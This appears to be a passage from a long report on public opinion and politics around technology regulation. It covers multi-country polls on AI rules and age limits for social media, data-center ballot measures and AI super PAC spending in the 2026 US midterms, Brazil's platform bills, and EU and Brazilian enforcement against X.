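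The averages also hide large differences between countries:

| Country | Safety or innovation? | Governments or firms? | National or international? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No significant preference | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No significant preference | International |
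| South Africa | Safety | No significant preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |

Chinese respondents leaned towards safety, but the result was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.072). Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology firms write the rules, even though their Supreme Court had blocked X the year before. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look to private bodies where they think the state lacks the capacity to regulate. Americans wanted safety and government authority, nearly the opposite of current federal policy.

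The researchers also asked how far people agreed that AI requires regulation, and average agreement was high in all seven countries. People agreed more if they thought AI was risky, or if they were older, richer, better educated or better informed about AI. Trust in technology firms made no significant difference, which is the hardest result to reconcile with the view that AI regulation is a product of the techlash. Left-right ideology and trust in government made no significant difference either.

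If anger at the firms drove the demand for AI rules, those who trusted the firms least should have wanted rules most. Distrust could still matter indirectly, for example if distrusting Meta makes someone think AI is dangerous. The analysis would miss that effect because it compares people who see AI as equally risky, and a survey taken at a single moment can't show whether the effect exists. But the simpler explanation is that people want rules for AI for much the same reason they want rules for aircraft, whatever they think of Boeing. It also fits Zilinsky and Zeitzoff's finding that a general unease about technology predicts opinions on technology policy. If this explanation is right, better public relations will do little to reduce the demand for AI regulation, but a serious accident would probably increase it.

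### Children and social media

Age limits for social media are popular almost everywhere. Ipsos' *Majorities in all countries now support banning under-14s from using social media* (2025) found that an average of 71% of people across 30 countries wanted to ban children under 14 from social media, with a majority in every country. The average had risen 6 points in a year, according to the Star-Telegram's *Should kids use social media?* The next Ipsos edition (2026) found that support was above its 2024 level in nearly all of 31 countries. Far fewer people wanted to ban AI from schools.

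YouGov found that 79% of respondents in France, 76% in Britain and 74% in Germany support an age limit of 16, according to the Lisbon Council (2026), a Brussels think tank. Poland is the exception, with 53% in favor and 39% opposed.

Americans are less sure. *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* (Gottfried and Anderson, 2026), a Pew survey of 9,750 adults, found that 56% supported a ban, 21% opposed it and 23% didn't know. Support was similar among Republicans (59%) and Democrats (54%). Far more people, 78%, supported requiring users to verify their age before they use social media, up from 71% in 2023, although civil-liberties groups regard age checks as the most dangerous part of these laws. Pew didn't specify in its question how people would verify their age.

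### What people will give up for safety

British pollsters have worded questions about a social media ban for under-16s in several ways, some of which mention possible drawbacks for adults. In June 2026, Ipsos' *2 in 3 support social media ban for under-16s* (2026) first asked 1,082 adults about a law that would make platforms use age-verification tools, then added conditions. The same month, IPPR's *Vast majority support clampdown on social media to protect children* (2026) offered the alternative of making companies remove unsuitable features and content instead of a ban. IPPR is a think tank that supports a ban.

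| What the pollster asked Britons about | In favor of the ban |
|---|---|
| A ban for under-16s (Lisbon Council) | 76% |
| A ban that platforms enforce with age-verification tools (Ipsos) | 69% |
| The same, if everyone must upload an ID or credit card (Ipsos) | 50% |
| The same, if the law also bans virtual private networks (Ipsos) | 48% |
| A ban, with safer platforms as the alternative (IPPR) | 44% |

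About one Briton in five stops supporting a ban with age checks once the pollster explains that the checks might apply to them. Half the public still supports it, so the privacy objection reduces support without producing a majority against the ban. Some people may also mistake a risk to their data for a protection. In the Ipsos poll, 46% expected the law to help them keep their data secure and only 18% expected it to make that harder, although a new store of identity documents would give hackers another target.

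The 44% in the IPPR survey matters just as much. Around eight in ten people wanted either a ban or safer platforms, and most of them say yes when asked only whether they support a ban. Only one in seven trusted government ministers to decide which platforms to ban.

Free speech divides Americans along party lines more sharply than privacy does. Pew has asked whether the government should restrict false information online even if that limits people's freedom to publish or read it. Support rose from 39% in 2018 to 55% in 2023. Nearly all of the increase came from Democrats, whose support rose from 40% to 70%, while Republican support stayed just under 40%. English and colleagues asked people in Europe a vaguer question, whether social media rules were too tight or too relaxed. In France, 63% said too relaxed and 6% said too tight. But people who answered "too relaxed" might have been thinking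 of scams, pornography or political lies, and only some of the rules against these would restrict lawful speech.

Hardly any of these polls include the people the bans would affect. LSE's *Social media bans risk excluding children from important opportunities* (2026) reports that 45% of 29,169 Europeans aged 9 to 16 agreed that an age ban would limit their freedom and rights. LSE's announcement wrongly calls this a majority. Very few of the children surveyed are old enough to vote.

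### Where the mood is weak

India is the clearest case of a large democracy where the techlash has not taken hold. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, agreement that AI requires regulation was lowest in India and South Africa, though still above the midpoint of the scale. Edelman found that 74% of Indians trust foreign companies, compared with 34% of Germans. In Ipsos (2026), only 26% of Indians would ban AI from schools, while 61% say they would not.

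Yet in the same Ipsos survey, 78% of Indians wanted to keep children under 14 off social media, and 57% wanted to ban smartphones in schools. Indian parents worry about phones much as French parents do, but they don't conclude that technology companies threaten the country. Ipsos also found that Indians were the most optimistic of 31 nationalities about young people's future, with 72% expecting it to be bright. People who expect to gain from change have less reason to resent the companies behind it. These surveys probably make India look somewhat more uniform than it is. Lundgren and Tallberg, for instance, used an online panel, which will have missed many poor and rural people.

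Within Europe, support for tighter social media rules is weaker in the east. In a survey by English and colleagues, only 27% of people in both Romania and Poland wanted tighter rules, compared with 61% in Britain. Even so, more Romanians and Poles wanted tighter rules than looser ones.

### How much people care

Each month Gallup asks Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. In April 2026, 1% named "advancement of computers/technology", and less than half a percent did in every other month from January to July (Gallup, 2026). In July that was fewer than about six of 1,200 people, while 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living.

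When voters are asked for their single main problem, technology counts only if it outranks every other concern, and answers about it can end up under other headings. Someone angry that a data center has raised their electricity bill may well say "the cost of living". Someone who has lost work to AI may say "jobs", but there can't be many such people, because unemployment never got above 3% in those months. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in the 2026 midterms, told a Newsweek event that voters were less angry about any one use of AI than about a world moving too fast for them to control, a complaint that a pollster would have trouble coding as technology.

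Technology also ranks low in surveys that offer a list of issues. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that American voters' top priorities in October were the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, said that only 1% of voters in his firm's post-election survey named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest share for any option. But Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reported that when voters in the survey were asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, AI companies and data centers ranked alongside health insurers and drug companies.

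An example shows how both results can be true. Take 1,000 voters, of whom 700 support a new law on technology firms, 200 oppose it and 100 have no opinion. One candidate backs the law and the other opposes it. Suppose 3% of the supporters care enough to choose a candidate on this issue alone. That is 21 people, and about half would have voted for the law's backer anyway, so about 10 switch to that candidate. The opponents are fewer but may care more, since some of them work for the firms. If 10% of them vote on this issue alone, that is 20 people, and about 10 switch to the candidate who opposes the law, so the law's backer gains no votes overall even though 70% of voters support the law.

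Now suppose the campaign for the law wins over all 100 people with no opinion, and they care about it as little as its other supporters do. The candidate who backs the law gains one or two votes. If instead the share of supporters who vote on the issue rises from 3% to 10%, about 25 more people switch to that candidate, which moves the margin by 5 percentage points. In this example, extra salience gains far more votes than extra support. If both candidates back the law, as they well might with child safety, nobody has a reason to switch.

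Concern about an issue can also grow for years without making it a priority for voters. A Pew survey described by SSRS (2026) found 52% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, but almost none of them call AI the country's main problem. AI may matter more to voters as a local issue. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites one poll that put living costs well ahead of AI and another in which 72% opposed an AI data center in their own community. National polls are bad at detecting issues that dominate politics in some counties but hardly come up in others.

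Evidence on salience from other countries is more limited but similar. When Ipsos asked people in 31 countries about the biggest challenges facing the young, mental health came first, ahead of poverty, the economy, housing and technology. In India 26% chose the effects of social media and technology, fewer than chose poverty or a mismatch between education and jobs. In 2025 YouGov asked people in nine countries to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. English and colleagues report that 13% picked robots or AI, one point fewer than picked the death of the bees. Britons support AI regulation at least as strongly as Americans do, but Gartside and Elliott (2026) report in *Rage Against The Machine* that protests against data centers in Britain were still tiny in July 2026.

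When voters care little about an issue, politicians have room to act in either direction. A minister can bring in an age limit knowing that most people approve and few will vote against the government because of it, or quietly drop a rule that the industry dislikes. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies usually get their way on issues most voters ignore, because only lobbyists pay close attention, and that they lose much of this advantage once the public starts to watch.

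## Whether public anger changes elections and laws

Americans started paying attention to data centers in 2026, so the November 3 midterm elections are a good test of Culpepper's theory of quiet politics. Public anger clearly changed the rules in dozens of towns, but its effect on who won the bigger races is much harder to establish.

### Why companies win obscure fights

In *Quiet Politics*, Culpepper compared how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulated hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Few voters had ever thought about these rules, and managers' organizations mostly got the ones they wanted, whichever party governed. They knew the subject far better than legislators or reporters did, and Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, count this advantage among the main sources of business influence. Politicians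 were more willing to defy business on executive pay, about which voters had strong opinions.

In *Billionaire Backlash*, Culpepper and Taeku Lee, a political scientist at Harvard, argue that public attention often comes from corporate scandals. Many people already want tighter control of large companies but have no occasion to say so, which political scientists call latent opinion. During a scandal, millions of people hear the same simple story at the same time, and politicians can see that the public is angry.

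Lee described their experiments in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann, 2026), a podcast interview. The two researchers surveyed nearly 70,000 people in six countries over almost a decade. They showed some participants a real news story about a corporate scandal and compared their answers with those of people who had not read it. Those who read the story were more supportive of regulation, and this effect was fairly consistent across countries and industries. Lee had expected stories about individual victims to have the strongest effect, but they mostly worked no better than a plain account of what the company had done.

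These experiments are good evidence about opinions, but they don't show that anyone will vote differently months later. Culpepper and Lee rely on case studies for the step from opinion to law. Their main American example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law on banks. According to Prospect magazine's review of their book, the 2008 financial crash had not been enough to produce strong rules. In April 2010 Senator Carl Levin questioned Goldman Sachs executives about emails in which staff called an investment they were selling to clients a "shitty deal". Senate Republicans, who had been blocking the bill, gave way within days. Culpepper says they disliked the bill as much as ever but did not want to defend Goldman Sachs on television.

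The government's fraud suit against Goldman Sachs, filed eleven days before the hearing, also put pressure on them. The victory was partly temporary, because in 2018 Congress exempted a number of smaller banks from some of the rules. One of those banks, Silicon Valley Bank, collapsed in 2023. Culpepper expects scandals to produce laws that lobbyists then weaken.

He also credits Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, with using the Cambridge Analytica scandal to push through the DSA and the DMA. That connection is looser, because the scandal broke in March 2018 and the Commission did not propose the laws until December 2020. The DMA also deals with problems Vestager already knew from her long antitrust cases against Google. The scandal probably made others more receptive to a law she had other reasons to want.

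### When users protect the company

Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen, a political scientist at MIT, think the largest platforms have a source of influence that older monopolies lacked, which they call platform power. A steel company could put pressure on politicians by threatening to close a factory. Google employs relatively few people, but a politician who interferes with its search engine will annoy almost everyone. Platform power works without any lobbying, because politicians can guess how voters would react.

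In 2015 Bill de Blasio, the mayor of New York, proposed a cap on the number of Uber cars. Uber added a feature to its app that showed riders how long they would wait under his plan, and he dropped the plan within a week. Appealing to users does not always protect a company. Google used its services to lobby Australians against a law that would make it pay for news, as Thelen discussed with Good Authority, a political science website, but parliament passed the law in 2021. New York capped the number of ride-hailing cars in 2018, after several drivers had killed themselves.

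Culpepper and Thelen explain such defeats by distinguishing between consumers and citizens. People side with Uber when they think about cheap rides, but become more willing to regulate when they think about elections or privacy. The distinction is plausible, but it can explain any result after the fact, since one can always attribute a platform's win to people thinking as consumers and its loss to people thinking as citizens. The theory would be more useful if it predicted which issues will make people think as citizens.

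It does clearly predict that AI companies can't count on any of their hundreds of millions of satisfied users to turn up at a zoning meeting about a data center. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day doesn't know which building the answers come from, and a town that bans data centers does not lose access to chatbots.

### The local votes

In February 2026 the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers. Few people usually follow rezoning decisions, but residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the November ballot. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that about 80% of voters chose to overturn them, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

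Wilmington's were four of 41 local measures on data centers in ten states. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, gives the results compiled by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections:

| What the measure would do | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban data centers, fully or partly | 17 | All passed |
| Pause building for six months | 3 | All passed |
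| Set conditions, such as zoning, a public vote or a financial guarantee | 6 | 5 passed, 1 failed |
| Let development go ahead on a particular site | 6 | All failed |
| Record residents' opinion, with no legal force | 9 | All went against data centers |

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. Harwood is also the only exception in a broader count of 47 measures by Alex Lundry, a pollster who ran his own tracker of the votes. His figures also show that wording mattered. The side that wanted restrictions averaged 81% when the ballot asked whether people wanted data centers, and 51% on procedural rules, such as Harwood's, that never mentioned them.

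Only about 260,000 people voted on Lundry's 47 measures, well under 1% of the national electorate, and most of them lived in places where someone had already made data centers an issue. Still, their views seem to have been close to those of voters nationally. They cast 73% of their votes for the side that wanted restrictions, and in NBC and CBS's national exit polls, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their own community.

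These votes are the election's strongest evidence for the theory of quiet politics. Local officials had negotiated with developers while few residents were watching, then lost badly once residents could vote on the result. But people who vote against a data center don't necessarily oppose technology firms. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers in the country as a whole, while 65% opposed one in their own town. Many evidently object more to the location than to the industry.

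### What voters told the exit pollsters

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the top issue. That is a remarkable figure for something that hardly anyone would have mentioned in 2024. It is also hard to reconcile with the surveys in which 1% to 3% of voters named AI or data centers as their main concern. The explanation lies partly in how pollsters put the question. Lundry collects several versions:

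| What the pollster asked | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Were AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in your vote? (NBC) | 56% |
| Were AI data centers crucial? (AP) | About 25% |
| How much did candidates' positions on data centers influence your vote? (TrueDot, "a lot" or "some") | 57% |
| Did their positions influence your vote at all, and if so, how much? (TrueDot) | 33% |
| What was the most important issue in your vote? (TrueDot, choosing data centers) | 3% |

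The two middle TrueDot questions come from an experiment. The firm randomly split its 1,952 registered voters in half and asked each half one version. The only difference was that the second version first let people say that data centers had not influenced them, which lowered the result by 24 points. OpenAI paid for the survey and presumably preferred the lower number, but the random split makes the comparison trustworthy. Many voters will say that any issue a pollster mentions had some influence on them. The CBS and NBC figures therefore probably overstate how many votes data centers influenced, while the question about the single most important issue understates it.

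Corruption and the cost of living ranked far higher than data centers. In NBC's exit poll, 90% of respondents called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living. The war in Iran and immigration enforcement also came well ahead of data centers.

Most people who opposed data centers voted Democratic, and CBS reports that this opposition benefited Democrats. But most opponents could have voted Democratic even if data centers changed no votes, because Democrats were more likely to oppose them. In CBS's exit poll, 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. If 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans all voted for their own party, 87 of the 149 opponents, or 58%, would vote Democratic. The same problem affects the Ohio Senate race, where CBS News (2026) found that opponents of data centers voted for the Democrat, Sherrod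 Brown. He also led among people who rated the economy badly.

The issue could have mattered even though most Republicans who opposed data centers voted Republican anyway, because a small number of voters can decide a close election. If Republicans make up 45% of voters, 62% of them oppose data centers, and one in thirty of those opponents switches sides, the margin moves by nearly two points. A poll could easily miss a change of that size.

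To detect whether opposition to data centers changed votes, a pollster would have to compare voters who had the same party and the same view of the economy but disagreed about data centers. None of the surveys that Democrats cite does this. Four researchers at the University of Massachusetts write in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that the industry's unpopularity may have contributed to the Republicans' poor results. They cite an August survey in which 65% of Americans, including 52% of Republicans, opposed data centers in their communities. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that a poll for the advocacy group Climate Power found a 21-point Democratic advantage on data centers among battleground voters, but voters can prefer a party's position on one issue and still choose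 a candidate for other reasons.

Technology and the economy are also less separate as issues than either side suggests. Voters in TrueDot's survey worried most about higher electricity bills, ahead of harm from AI itself. University of Houston researchers found that 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their own bill. Lundry calls the midterms an affordability election in which data centers were the visible part. Unlike grocery prices, a building is something people can vote against. If he is right, much of the anger would fade if electricity became cheaper, though that would not satisfy people who object to Meta's power over speech.

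### The governors' races

*Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centers ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Amy Acton won in Ohio. The biggest surprise was Texas, where Gina Hinojosa defeated Greg Abbott after campaigning for a moratorium on new data centers until the state passed a law on their effects on water, electricity, air and property rights. *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026) cites an estimate that Texas accounts for 41% of the data center capacity due to open in the United States in 2028.

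But Democrats were winning almost everywhere. Two days after the election, they had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, the second-largest gain by either party since 2016, according to Bonatesta. Many of those seats were in places with no data center dispute, so a candidate who attacked data centers and won might have won even if they had attacked something else.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, reports that Democrats who put data centers at the front of their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Its writer, Christian Britschgi, still thinks it was a data center election, and suggests that the ads failed because Republican candidates had turned against data centers too, which left less to argue about. Another possible explanation is that campaigns are most likely to try a new line of attack in difficult races, where they do worst anyway.

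Ohio's Senate contest fits Britschgi's account fairly well. Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". Before the election Husted sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need, but it failed to pass. Brown won by about five points. Husted's bill is a sign that an issue's prominence changes politicians' behavior even when nobody can count the votes it moves. Democratic campaigns and their allies also spent $140 million on advertising against data centers, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). They may have misjudged the voters, but they evidently thought the issue was worth the money.

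### Did voters punish AI's supporters?

Newsweek had rated every member of Congress on AI policy, from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). By the day after the election, 15 House Republicans had lost their seats, including 13 boosters. The magazine concluded that lawmakers who most favored AI were the most likely to lose.

The figure means little without the share of all House Republicans who are boosters, which Newsweek doesn't give. If 80% are, about 12 of any 15 would be boosters on average, and 13 or more would turn up by chance about two times in five. If only half are, 13 or more would turn up by chance about once in 270 times, which would be striking. Newsweek reports that congressional Republicans average 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, so a defeated Republican was likely to have supported data centers whatever voters thought of them. The parties were close on the other four parts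 of the scorecard, so party membership may not explain the overall scores as well.

Safe seats complicate this further, because a Republican skeptic from a heavily Republican district had no realistic chance of losing. A fair comparison would match boosters and skeptics of the same party in equally competitive districts, but 15 defeats may be too few for that.

Democrats also attacked Republican incumbents over a 2025 vote to block state AI laws. Curi reports that challengers who used this attack won in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. But nearly every House Republican voted this way because the measure was part of Trump's main budget bill, so the vote can't explain why some of them lost and others kept their seats.

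### What the AI industry's money bought

Two networks of super PACs representing rival parts of the AI industry spent a combined $79 million in 68 House and Senate contests, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national set of rules. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

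Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law and was running for Congress. In the Democratic primary in June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the opponents of regulation defeated Bores without getting a friendlier nominee.

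Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported at the time that the spending had also made AI a more visible issue for voters. Under Culpepper's theory, buying millions of dollars of election advertising would be a mistake for a company that does best when the public isn't paying attention.

The AI industry's super PAC networks became more cautious after the primaries. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analyzed federal spending records a few days before the election and found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the industry had realized how unpopular it was. They may be right, but super PACs also have another reason to prefer safe seats, because backing a candidate who is sure to win earns goodwill and improves their success rate.

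Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, advertises its win rate. Its network backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general-election race. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Crypto and AI super PACs backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, calculates that across all twelve they spent $74.7 million on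 the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

The crypto results suggest that AI-backed candidates lost because they were Republicans in close races, in a year when Republicans lost such races, rather than because voters punished them for taking AI money. The crypto industry had also backed Republicans in close races, and its money did just as badly, although cryptocurrency was much less prominent than data centers in 2026. In one race, $64 million in crypto money failed to keep Brown out of the Senate. Most of the Republicans whom Public First supported in close races also lost, although it campaigns for stronger AI safeguards.

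The defeats could still weaken the industry in Congress. White argues that much of these groups' influence comes from lawmakers' fear that a super PAC will spend heavily against them. That fear was reasonable after Brown lost his seat in 2024 and Fairshake claimed the credit, but it is less so now that he has won Ohio's other Senate seat despite the industry's spending. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still ended the cycle with just over $20 million left.

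### California's billionaire tax

California voted on Proposition 40, which would have imposed a 5% tax on the wealth of people and trusts with more than $1 billion. The measure targeted the people behind the large technology firms more directly than any zoning dispute. The morning after the election, it appeared to be heading for defeat, according to Curi. If anger at technology billionaires were as strong as the local votes suggest, the measure should have done well in a state that Democrats dominate.

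The tax would have applied to every billionaire, whatever the source of the money, and technology executives helped to fund a large campaign against it. Several prominent Democrats also opposed it, including Governor Gavin Newsom. Opponents of such taxes warn that the rich will leave, taking their tax payments and investments with them. Political scientists call the influence that comes from this possibility structural power, and it can work even when the public is paying close attention. Anyone in Wilmington could oppose a data center without expecting to pay for it, but a Californian who disliked billionaires could still worry that the state would have less money for schools if they left.

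The result is evidence against the idea that voters in 2026 would support anything that hurt the technology industry. It is still consistent with the theory of quiet politics, under which companies lose some, but not necessarily all, of their advantage when an issue becomes prominent.

### Two bills in Brazil

Brazil's Congress considered two major bills on online platforms between 2023 and 2025. People were angry both times, but only the second bill became law.

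The first, which Brazilians called the fake news bill, would have given platforms wider duties to deal with illegal content. The government pushed for it in early 2023. Supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro had stormed the country's main government buildings that January after organizing on social media, and in April a man killed four children at a nursery. The lower house of Congress voted to fast-track the bill and planned a final vote for May 2.

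The day before, Google put a link on its Brazilian home page warning that the bill could increase confusion about what was true. The government threatened fines unless Google labeled the link as advertising, and Google removed it. By then the bill's supporters no longer had enough votes. They postponed the final vote, and the speaker of the house abandoned the text the following year.

Google's campaign was an example of the platform power that Culpepper and Thelen describe, but it did not defeat the bill alone. Bolsonaro's party and many evangelical legislators had called the bill censorship, and they could tell their voters that it threatened voters' right to speak.

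In August 2025 a Brazilian YouTuber known as Felca published a video about people who made money from sexualized videos of children, and about how platforms' algorithms recommended such material. It drew tens of millions of views. A bill to protect children online had been in Brazil's Congress since 2022. Both houses passed it within a month of the video, and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed it in September.

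The second case closely matches Culpepper and Lee's account of Goldman Sachs, since both involved a scandal anyone could understand and a bill ready to pass. The riot of January 2023 had been at least as prominent, but half the country's politicians sympathized with Bolsonaro, whereas none wanted to defend the people in Felca's video.

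## How governments put pressure on global firms, and how firms and Washington push back

A country that passes a law like Brazil's still has to make foreign companies obey it. Their executives, engineers and most of their money are usually in the United States, where a Brazilian judge has no authority. Enforcement therefore depends on leverage, meaning what a government can threaten or withhold to make a company or another government comply. Companies have leverage too, because they can withdraw a service people like, and since 2025 they have had much more help from Washington.

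### From fines to blocking

Fines are the mildest common tool. European law allows fines of up to 6% or 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, but actual fines on the biggest firms have been far smaller. In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million, or about $1 billion, under the DMA. *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026) puts the previous year's revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at $403 billion, so the fine equaled about 22 hours of sales. Australia can fine a platform up to A$49.5 million for failing to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, according to Context's *AI, bans and facial scans*. That maximum equals about an hour and a half of Meta's revenue.

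An order to change a product can cost a company more, because the company loses whatever the feature was earning. In April 2024 an app called TikTok Lite was offering users in France and Spain vouchers for watching videos. The Commission opened a case under the DSA and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, and in August it made a binding promise not to bring them back in the EU.

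Some governments threaten executives personally. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, senior managers can go to prison for certain offenses, such as failing to give Ofcom the information it demands. In August 2024 French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, in an investigation into crime on the service. A month later Telegram said it would give the phone numbers and IP addresses of suspected criminals to authorities that made valid legal requests. Threats to individuals can also work for bad purposes, as in 2021, when Russian officials threatened local staff of Apple and Google with prosecution until the companies removed an opposition voting app.

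A digital services tax takes a share, usually 2% or 3%, of the revenue a company earns from users in a country. Governments tax revenue rather than profit because large technology firms can book their profits in low-tax countries. For a company with a 20% profit margin, a 3% tax on revenue takes the same amount as a 15% tax on profit. But the tax gives companies no reason to protect children or treat rivals fairly, since they owe it either way. Google and Amazon also passed much of the cost of Britain's tax on to advertisers and merchants through higher fees.

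A government's most forceful tool is blocking a service, usually by ordering internet providers to stop carrying it. The company then loses all its business in the country, but its users lose the service too, and some governments block platforms mainly to silence critics.

### When a company obeys

A simple model helps to explain why some of these threats work and others fail. Write *C* for what it would cost a company to obey a rule, *F* for the fine and *p* for the chance of having to pay it. Write *L* for the profit the company would lose if the government shut it out of the market, and *q* for the chance of that. A company that cares only about money obeys when

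*C* < *pF* + *qL*

The Commission opened a case against X under the DSA on December 18, 2023, and fined it €120 million on December 5, 2025, according to Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. It based the amount on the gravity, duration and impact of the breaches. The Commission found three breaches, according to Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. X sold blue check marks that misled users about who had been verified, which exposed them to impersonation scams. Its public record of advertisements was incomplete and unreliable, and it obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data.

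X does not publish full accounts, but outside estimates put its 2025 revenue at a little under $3 billion. The fine was roughly 5% of that, a much heavier burden than Google's. But X may have had little reason to obey in 2023. If it put the chance of a fine at one half, the expected fine was €60 million, payable years later. Nobody was seriously threatening to block X in Europe, so *qL* was close to zero. If selling check marks and keeping researchers out were worth more than €60 million to X, it made sense to carry on.

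The fine changed that calculation, because the DSA lets the Commission charge a company that still doesn't comply up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For X that could come to about €125 million a year, and there was little doubt that the Commission would find a breach. X then offered a plan to correct the faults. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved the plan in July 2026, and Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission called it an important step in the right direction.

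X has about six months from then to carry out the plan, according to Novinky.cz's *Brusel přitvrzuje vůči síti X* (2026), so as of December 2026 it is too early to know whether it will. X is also asking the EU's courts to cancel the fine, and the US government has said it will join the case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. A company can sensibly comply and sue at the same time, since changing a check mark costs little and winning in court would get its money back.

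The Commission imposed its first DSA fine more than two years after the largest platforms' duties began. The fine was for a lack of transparency, the easiest kind of breach to prove. Cases about harm to users are harder. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes how the Commission has begun to test companies' own risk assessments, especially on children's safety and addictive design. In February the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive enough to break the law. A final decision like that would threaten much more of a platform's income than a rule about check marks, so *C* would be far higher and the company would have more reason to fight.

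### Brazil against X

The dispute between X and Brazil's Supreme Court began over accounts that Justice Alexandre de Moraes had ordered the company to block. Moraes was leading investigations into false news and attacks on Brazilian democracy, and many of the accounts belonged to supporters of Jair Bolsonaro. In April 2024 Elon Musk called the orders censorship and said X would restore the accounts. Moraes added him to an investigation and threatened daily fines.

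On August 17 X closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. The closure removed the person he could most easily pressure, but Brazilian law requires foreign companies operating in Brazil to have a legal representative there. On August 28 Moraes gave X 24 hours to appoint one. X refused, and on August 30 he ordered internet providers to block the service, which had more than 20 million users in Brazil.

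Moraes also set a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000, for anyone who reached X through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. He froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX, to cover fines that X owed. Starlink at first refused to block X, then complied. On September 2 a five-judge panel unanimously upheld the block.

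X came back online for many Brazilians on September 18, after it changed the network services that carried its traffic. Moraes threatened a further fine of 5 million reais a day, and X appointed a representative within days. It blocked the accounts and paid fines of 28.6 million reais, about $5 million. The court restored the service on October 8, after 39 days.

The fines were too small to explain why X gave in. The block turned *qL* from a remote possibility into a loss that grew every day, as millions of Brazilians joined Bluesky, a rival network. Obeying was a small burden by comparison, since X had only to hire a representative and block a limited number of accounts. Musk presented the dispute as a matter of principle, but X had already restricted posts in India and Turkey on government orders.

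Brazil's victory did harm that the model leaves out. Moraes punished users who had only opened an app, and took money from Starlink, which had different shareholders from X. Many of his orders to block accounts were secret, so the public couldn't judge whether they were justified. The episode is good evidence that blocking a platform can make its owner obey, but it doesn't show whether the owner should have obeyed.

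### Paying for news

Australia and Canada found that companies can withdraw the part of a service that a rule covers instead of obeying or defying the rule.

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 lets the government designate a platform, which must then negotiate with news publishers over payment. If they can't agree, each side submits a final offer and an arbitrator picks one of the two. An extreme offer is likely to lose, so both sides have a reason to make a moderate one. Facebook objected that publishers chose to post their stories on its service and gained readers from it.

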